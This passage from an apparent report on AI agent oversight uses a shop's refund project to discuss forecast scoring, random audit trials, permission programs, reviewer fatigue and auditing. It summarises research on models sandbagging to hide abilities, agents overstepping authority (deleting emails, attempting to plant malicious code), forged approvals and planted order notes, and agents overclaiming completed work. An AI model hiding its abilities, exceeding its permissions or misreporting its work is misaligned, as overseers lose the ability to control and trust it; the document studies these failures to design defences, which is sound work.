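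The treatment of unscored forecasts can give an agent an incentive to misstate its ability. Suppose the agent loses points equal to its Brier score on each scored forecast and loses nothing on unscored ones. An honest agent then loses about 0.19 points on average for a part it has a 75% chance of completing, and it can avoid the loss by having the part handed over. If the agent instead receives 1 minus the Brier score for each scored forecast, an honest agent gains at least 0.75 points on average for every part it attempts and nothing for the rest, so it gains by overstating its ability. The two scoring rules are equivalent when every forecast is scored, and a developer could easily choose one without noticing the difference.

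As with overstating, training can produce this habit in an agent that doesn't understand its situation, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026). Training a model not to refuse may not solve the problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that if such training corrects only open refusals, the model could learn to accept the work and do it badly.

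### Deliberate concealment

*Sandbagging* means that a model conceals what it can do, for example to avoid restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability. In a declaration, a sandbagging model would give a low forecast and might back it up with poor work.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two. In 160 person-hours, without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended one of the sandbagging models as the only one safe to deploy. With another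 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

The researchers then checked which methods could have worked:

| Method | On the two sandbagging models | On honest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading records of their work | Missed one, raised some suspicion of the other | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | No clear signal | Often raised scores just as much |
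| Deception probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations | Flagged one on many tests, failed on the other | Some false alarms |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores too |
| Training on a different task | Worked only on the model that underperformed on many tasks | Sometimes raised scores too |
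| Training not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |

Even in an easier practice round, where reading the records worked better, the team caught only one of two sandbagging models, though it accused no honest ones. The shop is therefore unlikely to recognise a well-hidden ability from the agent's explanation of why a part is too hard.

Training on a single demonstration was the most successful method, but it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after such training, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters less for a declaration than for an investigation, because if the agent can do the part after training, the developer has solved the practical problem, whatever caused the underperformance.

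The result may not hold for other models. The two sandbagging models came from the same original model, the tests had clear right answers, and the researchers had directly trained the models to underperform. A model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist training meant to correct it. The shop could give its agent's supplier a finished example of a part the agent keeps declining.

### What makes a capable agent reveal itself

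Bergemann and colleagues approach the problem through incentives instead of detection. They start from the observation that an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't, except by luck, pass one that is beyond its ability. A test result therefore sets only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The same is true of finished work, but not of declarations, in which an agent can give a number that is too high or too low.

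In their sandbagging example, a person tests an agent and limits its actions based on the result. The agent's preferences differ somewhat from the person's. In a version for the shop, the agent might pay refunds itself. Correct refunds are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the harm from a wrong payment grows with the square of the error. A strong agent can process payments of up to $100 but prefers to overpay customers by $30. A weak agent can process only up to $80 and prefers to overpay by $10. The shop can't see which agent it has and can only test the agent and cap its payments.

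The best cap equals the average correct refund among the cases where the cap limits the agent. For the strong agent this is $70, because a $70 cap limits it whenever the correct refund is above $40, and correct refunds between $40 and $100 average $70. The same calculation gives $90 for the weak agent, but it can't pay more than $80 anyway, so an $80 cap is just as good.

If the shop caps payments at $70 for an agent that passes a test at $100 and at $80 for one that fails, the strong agent will fail on purpose to get the higher cap. The best the shop can do is give both kinds of agent the same cap, which makes the test useless. That cap should be about $78 if the two kinds are equally likely.

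Now suppose the strong agent overpays by $10 and the weak one by $30. The best caps are $90 for the strong agent and $70 for the weak one. The strong agent gains by passing the test, and the weak one can't pass it. The shop does as well as if it had known which agent it had.

For an agent to show its true ability in tests, therefore, showing more ability must never reduce its permissions. More generally, a capable agent must gain at least as much by revealing its ability as by posing as a weaker one. The shop's labels meet the first requirement because a higher forecast never brings less freedom, so an agent that wants only more freedom has no reason to understate its ability.

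The agent whose training takes away 4 points for a failure has a reason to understate its ability. At the payment connection, where it has a 70% chance of success, trying loses 0.5 points on average, while handing over scores zero. To make the agent willing to try, the developer has to add at least 0.5 points on average, which requires a bonus of about 0.71 points (0.5/0.7) if it is given only for success. Even with that bonus, an agent with a 30% chance would lose about 2.3 points on average by trying, so it would have no reason to claim it could do the part. Cutting the penalty for failure from 4 points to about 2.3 would have the same effect. A bonus just for claiming the ability would be worse, because any agent could collect it.

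Bergemann and colleagues call their work preliminary and their examples deliberately stylised. Whoever sets the caps has to know how the agent's bias changes with its ability, and nobody knows this for a real coding agent. Still, the condition suggests that a team may give an agent a reason to do badly if the team responds to every success with harder work and heavier penalties, or with tighter restrictions.

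### Why declined work leaves no evidence

When the shop's agent forecasts a 60% chance of successfully converting the old refund records, a developer converts them instead. If the agent would have succeeded 95% of the time, the shop has no data showing that the forecast was too low. The agent could decline every part except those it is nearly certain to complete, and it would look excellent on every measure the shop can calculate, with forecasts of 98% and a success rate of 98%.

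*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that a decision maker takes only one of the available actions, so it can't tell whether it missed something important about the others. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies how to judge a decision maker. In one case, projects arrive one after another, and a decision maker accepts or rejects each while an adviser recommends what to do. An observer sees results only for accepted projects and wants to know which of the two is better informed. If they choose at the same time, a scoring method can reveal this in the long run, but a decision maker who cares only about winning the comparison then makes poor decisions. Babichenko proves that with two options, no such method can both identify the better-informed party and secure more than half of the best possible results, and tossing a coin already secures half.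 A team that rewarded agents for looking good on the work they accept could have the same problem.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a setting in which a decision maker asks experts to forecast the result of each option, then picks the option that looks best. The experts forecast in turn, and each earns a score for improving on the previous forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule gives every expert a reason to be honest in this setting. With a single expert, a scoring rule can at least get the expert to reveal which option they think is best.

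In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem with a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that the forecast for B is correct. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, nobody finds out how A would have done, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for having corrected A's forecast. The expert doesn't care which developer is hired and lies only so that the forecast for A will be scored.

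### Trying a random share of the declined parts

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the shop lets the agent attempt a part with probability *π*. If the agent attempts it, the forecast's score *s* counts as *s*/*π*, and otherwise it counts as zero. The average is *π* × *s*/*π* = *s*. As *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also notes, the expected score no longer depends on how likely the decision maker was to choose the action, so the agent can't escape the score by having the part handed over.

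Chen and colleagues prove that the randomness is necessary. If an option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can reward an honest forecast about it over a false one. In its declaration, the agent forecasts only what would happen if it tried, so the shop needs to randomise only whether the agent tries.

Suppose the agent attempts every part with a forecast of at least 70%, and each of those scores counts once. The shop also picks 5% of the parts with lower forecasts at random for an *audit trial*, an attempt that somebody checks independently. Each of those scores counts 20 times (1/0.05). Under the Brier score, an agent that reports 30% when its true chance is 80% loses an average of 0.25 points compared with an honest report. It would lose only 0.0125 if trial scores counted once, and nothing if there were no trials.

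The disadvantage is that the scores become much noisier. Suppose the agent gives 200 declined parts a forecast of 30% each. The shop wants to know whether 30% is right or the true chance is 80%:

| True chance | Average Brier score | Standard deviation of the average, all 200 tried | Standard deviation, 5% tried and counted 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

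If the agent tried every part, the two cases would be impossible to confuse. With 5% trials, the averages are still 0.21 and 0.41, but chance alone could easily move either by 0.1 or more. When the forecasts are right, the variance of the average is 45 times what it would be if the agent tried everything. A single result can also have a large effect. If an honest agent forecasts 30% and succeeds in a trial, its penalty is 0.49 × 20, or 9.8 points, in a training scheme where completing a part might earn 1 point. A smaller share of trials makes this worse, because at 1% each trial would count 100 times. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of a trial approaches zero.

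The reweighting is for the agent's incentives, so a developer needs it when using the scores in training. A team that only wants to know whether the agent understates its ability can ignore the weights and count successes. Trying 5% of 200 parts gives about ten trials. An agent with a true 30% chance of success on each part would succeed in six or more of the ten only about 5% of the time, while an agent with a true 80% chance would do so about 97% of the time. Smaller understatements take many more trials to detect.

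The trials can save more than they cost. If a person spends $20 checking each one and a developer still does the real work, ten trials cost $200. If the agent's true chance of success is 80%, the shop has been wasting $20 on each of the 200 parts, or $4,000.

Reweighting the scores doesn't remove other reasons to understate, such as a penalty for failure, so the developer has to correct that penalty directly. The agent that reports 69% instead of 75% to avoid the penalty still loses only 0.0036 points on average for the false forecast, and gains almost a quarter of a point by avoiding most of the work.

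Trials also can't make an agent do its best. An agent that is hiding an ability can forecast 0% and then fail the trial on purpose, and too large a forecasting reward can teach an agent to do the same. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can distinguish tests from real use well above chance, so the shop should make trials look like ordinary work and choose them only after the agent has made its forecasts. Even then, a failure is weak evidence that the agent was honest. If it repeatedly succeeds at parts it called hopeless, that is strong evidence that it misjudged them or didn't want to do them. Random trials are therefore best at finding honest underconfidence and habits left by training.

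### Alternatives to random trials

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker who only needs a recommendation can avoid choosing at random by asking a single expert which option to take and paying the expert according to the result. If the shop's agent earned more when a part cost the shop less, it would do best to recommend the cheapest label for each part. But the shop would have no forecast to correct or to compare with later results. The method also requires control over the agent's rewards, and an agent that wrongly believes it can't do a part would still recommend handing that part over.

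Another approach is to have several forecasters compete, so that one gains what another loses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that the decision maker can then always take the option that looks best. However, forecasts about the options it doesn't take still don't affect the score, so forecasters have no incentive either to lie about them or to make them accurate.

### Which declined parts the agent can try

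The safest trials take place in a copy of the environment. The agent can convert a copy of the old refund records while a developer converts the real ones, and the shop can compare the results. It can also write the refund calculation in a separate copy of the code and try the payment connection in the payment company's test account. If the agent fails, the shop loses only the time spent checking its work, so it could try half of the parts that can be tested this way instead of 5%. Each score would then count only twice, which removes most of the extra noise.

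A copy can differ from the real system. The payment company's test account might accept a second refund on an order when the live service would refuse it. Success in a copy shows only that the agent can do the part there, so the shop should move the part to supervised work first.

Some parts can be tried only on the real system, for example because a fault appears only under live traffic. The agent can try these under supervision if a reviewer can approve each change before it takes effect and somebody can undo it afterwards. If the agent's low forecast was right, this costs more than giving the part to the developer. For a part with a true chance of success of 30%, a supervised attempt costs the shop $160 on average, compared with $80 for the developer. A trial in a copy, with the developer still doing the real work, would cost $100. If the true chance is 80%, the supervised attempt costs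 $60 on average, which is less than the developer's $80.

The agent should not try a part of the work for real if a mistake could do serious harm before anyone can stop it. This rules out sending money to thousands of customers or deleting the only copy of the refund records. The accountant still decides how to book foreign refunds, but the agent can suggest a method and the shop can compare it with the accountant's choice. Whether the two agree doesn't establish whether the agent's suggestion is right.

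If the agent can't try a part even in a copy, the chance of a trial is zero, and Chen and colleagues' proof shows that no score can then reward honesty about that part. Trials of similar parts help only if the agent is equally open about those and the parts it can't try. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, training on other tasks did not help the model that underperformed on only one kind of task. The shop should leave forecasts for parts the agent can't try out of its score, and should not rely on them when deciding who does the work.

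## Carrying out the task under the declaration

The agent can start work once the team has settled the labels, but a label alone does not stop the agent from doing more than the label allows. The shop's agent may have handed over the old refund records but still have the password to the database that holds them. The evidence is against trusting the agent to keep to its labels.

### Why the agent's promise is not enough

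An agent can lose track of an instruction during a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was much bigger than the one Yue had tested the agent on. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the rule about waiting seems to have dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop.

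In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University measured how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 documented cases and built 286 test tasks from them. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. Four models attempted every task in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. No access controls prevented the agents from overstepping, but they could finish every task without it. They overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, program and effort to 26.6% for the worst.

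The tasks recreate situations that had tempted agents before, so the shop shouldn't expect trouble with one part in five. But the researchers counted only violations they had specified in advance, and the agents may have committed others.

Across the 24 combinations, the share of tasks that agents completed was not correlated with how often they overstepped. So even with a perfectly accurate forecast of success, the team can't tell whether the agent will stay within its part. Agents also overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

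Agents also cross limits that they state correctly when asked. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, lacked its usual cyber safeguards, and took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

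Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, when asked separately, the model answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued in every replay they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said that attacking would harm real people. For some models, however, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

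An agent also makes its declaration separately from doing the work, so it may not keep to it. The shop's agent could correctly mark the currency rules as handed over, then write some anyway when it can't finish the refund calculation without them. In a post about the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The shop likewise needs safeguards that prevent harm even if the agent doesn't follow its declaration.

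### Turning labels into permissions

The shop can enforce the labels with a program that sits between the agent and its tools and that the agent can't change. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes one. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that kind of action, then allows the action, asks the user or blocks it. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins, and if none applies, the program asks. At the shop, the labels could work like this:

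| Label | What the agent can do | What the program blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alone | Change the part's files and publish the change once the tests pass | Changes to any other part |
| supervised | Change a separate copy of the part's files | Publishing the change or using live payment keys before a reviewer approves |
| handed over | Read the files and leave notes for the developer | All changes |

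Some commercial platforms already make a similar distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action, and with "return of control", a person changes the details or adds information before the action runs.

Permissions apply to files and tools rather than to the labeled parts of a task, and the agent uses the same editor for all six parts. If the program relied on the agent to report which part it was working on, the agent could change the refund calculation while claiming to work on the order form. The program should therefore open one part at a time and let the agent change only that part's files.

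Blocking particular commands leaves an agent other ways to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when somebody refuses a request. An agent that can't run the shop's conversion script could write its own, so the shop should withhold the database password, not just block the script.

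Steps that the shop allows separately can also add up to something it has forbidden. Suppose the order form were marked as work the agent can do alone, and the agent put the refund calculation inside the form's code. The calculation would then go live without a review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. Reviewers should therefore see all the agent's changes to the shop's code together, including changes to the parts it works on alone.

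The team should also decide by hand which tools each rule covers. Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, and it let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the share of harmless tools held up rose from 4% to 7%.

### Revising the declaration during the work

The agent should be able to lower a label immediately, but only someone outside it should be able to raise one, because too much autonomy can harm the shop far more than an unnecessary handover. Gated exploration follows the same principle by requiring a system to ask before it uses a level of autonomy that the person hasn't allowed.

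To lower a label, the agent asks the program to take away a permission, and the program does so automatically. The agent can't get the permission back by reversing its decision. The reviewer or developer who takes over should also check the work already done, because the agent's doubts may apply to that too. An agent could lower labels to avoid work, so the team should include the parts with lowered labels in its random trials.

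Raising a label requires new evidence, because agents' forecasts during the work are not reliable enough to justify the change alone. For the payment connection, this evidence could come from trying the second refund named in the agent's form. If the service refuses the refund, the agent hands the part over immediately. If the service accepts it, the part stays supervised, because the new forecast is still too low for the agent to work alone.

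The agent might also propose converting a copy of the old refund records, which would make supervision the best label, but a person has to confirm that the originals are safe before the label changes. That approval must reach the program through a channel that the agent can't write to. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a forged approval or a persuasive message from somebody without authority encourages the agent to overstep.

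Some events should force a new declaration for the affected parts and for any parts that build on them. This list draws partly on the 14 kinds of pressure that Zhang and colleagues identified:

| Event | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- |
| The goal changes | The shop decides to refund shipping as well |
| Instructions conflict or have two meanings | A standing rule says to keep all records, but the task says to remove duplicates |
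| A tool or permission is missing | The payment company's test account stops working |
| A system differs from its documentation | The refund service requires a field that the manual doesn't mention |
| A result is unexpected | Whole-order refunds fail their tests after a change to single-item refunds |
| The work extends into another part | The refund calculation needs a currency rule that nobody has settled |
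| The agent loses context or runs on a new model | The software shortens a long conversation to make room |
| Somebody without authority asks for more | A note in a customer's order tells the agent to refund it |

The program pauses the affected parts of the task until the new declaration arrives, and the agent can continue with the rest. The program can detect a failed test or a missing tool without the agent's help. It can also repeat the limits whenever the software shortens the conversation, which might have saved Yue's emails. But the agent may be the only one to notice that an instruction has two meanings.

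If no label goes up, work can resume without a person, unless the goal has changed and the team has to define success again. The earlier forecasts stay on record, so the agent can't improve its score by revising a forecast just before a part fails.

### What reviewers and developers need

The $80 cost of handing over a part assumes a developer is free to do it. If waiting for a developer adds $30 in delays, handing over costs $110 and the threshold for supervision falls from 70% to 55%. The agent should then convert the old refund records under supervision, at an expected cost of $100. Whoever takes over a part should receive the agent's unfinished changes and a note of what it tried, so they don't repeat its work.

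Reviewers need to see what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script could contain anything. For the payment connection, the request should state what will change and whether the shop can undo it.

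It is less clear that reviewers benefit from seeing the agent's forecast. Participants in Israelsen and Ahmed's delivery experiment made better decisions when they saw the truck's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict when they switched, and that the quality of its explanations mattered. The paper also cites medical research in which showing confidence scores improved diagnoses.

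Explanations can mislead people too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The shop avoids some of this difficulty because a rule has already used the forecast to choose the label. For the review, a short, specific explanation of what could cause failure is probably more useful than the numerical forecast, because the reviewer can test it.

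### When people's checks get worse

Yan tested how well people stop an agent from exceeding its task. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through the same simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, another decided only on actions that a model referred to them, and a third set their own rules in advance.

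| | Decided on every action | Decided on referred actions | Set their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Frequent approvals seem to make people's checks worse eventually. Anthropic's paid testers, who worked through longer sessions, caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than early on. In this study, the people with the most prompts blocked the most, but each person took only about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to show the decline.

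The third group did badly mainly because most of its rules deferred the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions when prompted. Their "never" rules blocked every out-of-task action they covered. The shop's program should therefore block work on handed-over parts without letting anyone approve it.

Noticing an action outside the task isn't the same as finding a mistake in a refund calculation. Still, these results make it risky to assume that reviewers catch 80% of failures. If that share, *d*, falls to 0.4, the threshold for working alone falls from 97.5% to 95% (1 − 20/400), and the threshold for supervision rises from 70% to 90% (1 − 60/600). Taking the agent's forecasts as accurate, the labels change as follows:

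| Part | Forecast | Label at *d* = 0.8 | Cost supervised at *d* = 0.4 | Label at *d* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order form | 97% | supervised | $38 | alone ($30) |
| Tests for existing code | 95% | supervised | $50 | alone or supervised ($50) |
| Refund calculation | 80% | supervised | $140 | handed over ($80) |
| Payment connection | 70% | supervised | $200 | handed over ($80) |
| Old refund records | 60% | handed over | $260 | handed over ($80) |
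| Foreign currencies | 30% | handed over | $440 | handed over ($80) |

If the team keeps its old labels, the job costs $588 on average, compared with $400 under the new ones. The new labels give the agent more freedom on the order form because its reviewers have got worse, and a check that misses most failures isn't worth $20 on a part that rarely fails.

The job would cost $356 if reviewers caught 80% of failures, so it is worth trying to keep them alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, flagging approvals that look careless, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The shop also asks for fewer approvals, one per finished part instead of one per command.

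Supervising more parts can lower *d*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

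This result depends on the assumed fatigue, and nobody has fitted Turan's curve to real reviewers. If the shop's reviewer started at 80% and tired at the same rate, *d* would reach 0.4 20 reviews after fatigue set in. The team should therefore limit how many parts one person reviews in a day, and postpone the rest or hand them to someone else.

### Several agents and one person

Agents also need people to answer their questions during the work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. The simulated user also always replied and refused anything outside the task, whereas real users are busier and more lenient.

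*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can search for in existing records or request from the person. At the shop, the agent calculating the refund might not know how to divide a discount among the items in an order. Past orders may show the method, or only the manager may know it.

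For an agent with no other work to do, the best strategy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when the agent asks. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits for an answer. During the wait, another search is worthwhile if

*q*(*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *η* the cost of the person's answer, *w* the cost of one period's delay, *a* the chance that the person is free in any period, and *c* the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the information, so *q* falls until searching is no longer worthwhile.

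In one example, the person is free half the time, a delay and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent asks immediately if the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. Once it has asked, it keeps searching until five searches have failed.

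Letting agents withdraw questions can make the person answer more often. In another example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the information, one search settles whether they do, and the agent has one period of other work left. Without withdrawal, the agent searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the person answers half the time. With withdrawal, the agent asks immediately. Half the time, the person is free and answers while the agent does its other work. If the person is busy, the agent searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The person's chance of having to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the average total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because the task finishes sooner.

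That saving is small, and the model assumes that the person always answers correctly and never gets tired from answering. If each answer cost 1.2 instead of 1, asking immediately would no longer save anything. At the shop, the person answering questions may also review the refund calculation, so extra questions could take up their time and also make that review less careful.

The person also can't rank the questions by considering them one at a time. Suppose question A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer itself, while question B is less urgent but its agent probably won't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, it can be better to start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third question. In simulations, a method that accounted for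 how the tasks in each pair delayed each other had an average penalty 18% to 31% lower than three simpler rules for deciding when to ask.

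## Auditing declarations over time

The labels depend on forecasts, so the team has to keep checking whether the forecasts come true. At the shop, an audit has five steps:

1. Before the work starts, a program stores the declaration where the agent can't change it.
2. After the work ends, the program draws parts at random within each label.
3. Somebody other than the agent checks whether those parts succeeded.
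4. The team compares the results with the forecasts.
5. The team raises or lowers the agent's permissions, following rules it set beforehand.

### Storing the declaration and drawing the sample

The stored copy includes the parts, the definition of success for each, the forecasts, the labels and the model version. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade audit evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it. The agent's own account gets 0. A log gets 1 if the agent can't alter it but the agent's supplier can. A record gets 2 if nobody can alter it unnoticed after it is stored, for example because an outsider holds a digital fingerprint of it. Grade 3 also rules out records that were false from the start, which takes special hardware or cryptography. The shop can get close to grade 2 cheaply by sending a fingerprint of each declaration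 to its accountant.

A genuine record can still mislead if it covers less than people think. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a program that fingerprinted public web pages but stopped reading each one at about 8.4 million bytes. It stopped exactly at that limit for 74 addresses, so those fingerprints might have covered only the beginning of the page. They want every record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it leaves out and why. The shop's record should therefore include parts the agent abandoned or moved to a lower label, because otherwise its success rate would describe only the parts the agent chose to finish.

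The team draws the sample after the work ends so that the agent can't take extra care over the audited parts. It samples each label separately because the audit has to answer different questions about each. If a part done alone fails, only the audit may catch it. For supervised parts, the audit also measures what share of failures the reviewers catch. The team uses random trials to audit the parts that the agent handed over.

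The team can also audit parts that look suspicious, but should leave those results out of the success rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends a similar mix for audits that test whether researchers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. Auditors can choose some audits based on warning signs, but they choose others at random so that they can track trends.

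### Why the agent's closing report is not an outcome

An agent usually ends a task with a report of what it did. The report is easy to read, but agents often claim work they haven't done.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of 100 or more files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files always fitted in the model's working memory, and the agent was free to read them all. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They also planted defects to see whether the agents would report them.

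By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read at least a line of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
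| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects even more often, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

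Requiring agents to split the reading among subagents reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to 30.5%, mainly because agents completed more reviews. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Training hasn't solved the problem either. OpenAI had trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

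Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not an estimate for ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent reported that its change would create some missing database tables. The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it read because each began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

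The same study includes a detector that compares a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when just asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector could show the shop which reports to distrust. But an honest report can describe work that failed, so the team still has to check the outcome.

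Asking another model whether the task succeeded doesn't work well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service, where the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. In airline and retail, agents claimed success in nearly half of the tasks they failed. Language models judging the conversations never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting these false claims, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages swayed them. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of the tasks they failed. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check the result.

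A model from the agent's own family has a further weakness, because it may miss the same faults. Suppose the agent and the auditor each overlook 20% of faults. If they do so independently, both overlook 4%. In general, with a miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, both overlook

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 12%. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that at this correlation, any number of auditors of the same kind is worth no more than two independent ones.

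Automated tests are better evidence than reports but can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for a public set of software repairs, which rejected 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. Such errors matter most for work that rarely fails. If the shop's audit misses half of all failures, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will appear to succeed 97.5% of the time and qualify to work alone. The audit should therefore be stricter than the everyday review, which is practical because it covers only a sample. For example, the auditor might work out refunds by hand for some unusual orders, without first reading the agent's report or forecast.

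### How many parts to audit

The shop lets the agent work alone only if its chance of success is at least 97.5%. Suppose the team audits *n* parts of one kind and finds no failures. At a true success rate of 97.5%, the chance of this is 0.975ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 119. So 119 audited parts without a failure support a success rate of at least 97.5% with 95% confidence. With one failure, the team needs 188 parts in total, and with two it needs 250. The parts can come from supervised work, as long as the auditor judges the agent's work as it was before anyone corrected it.

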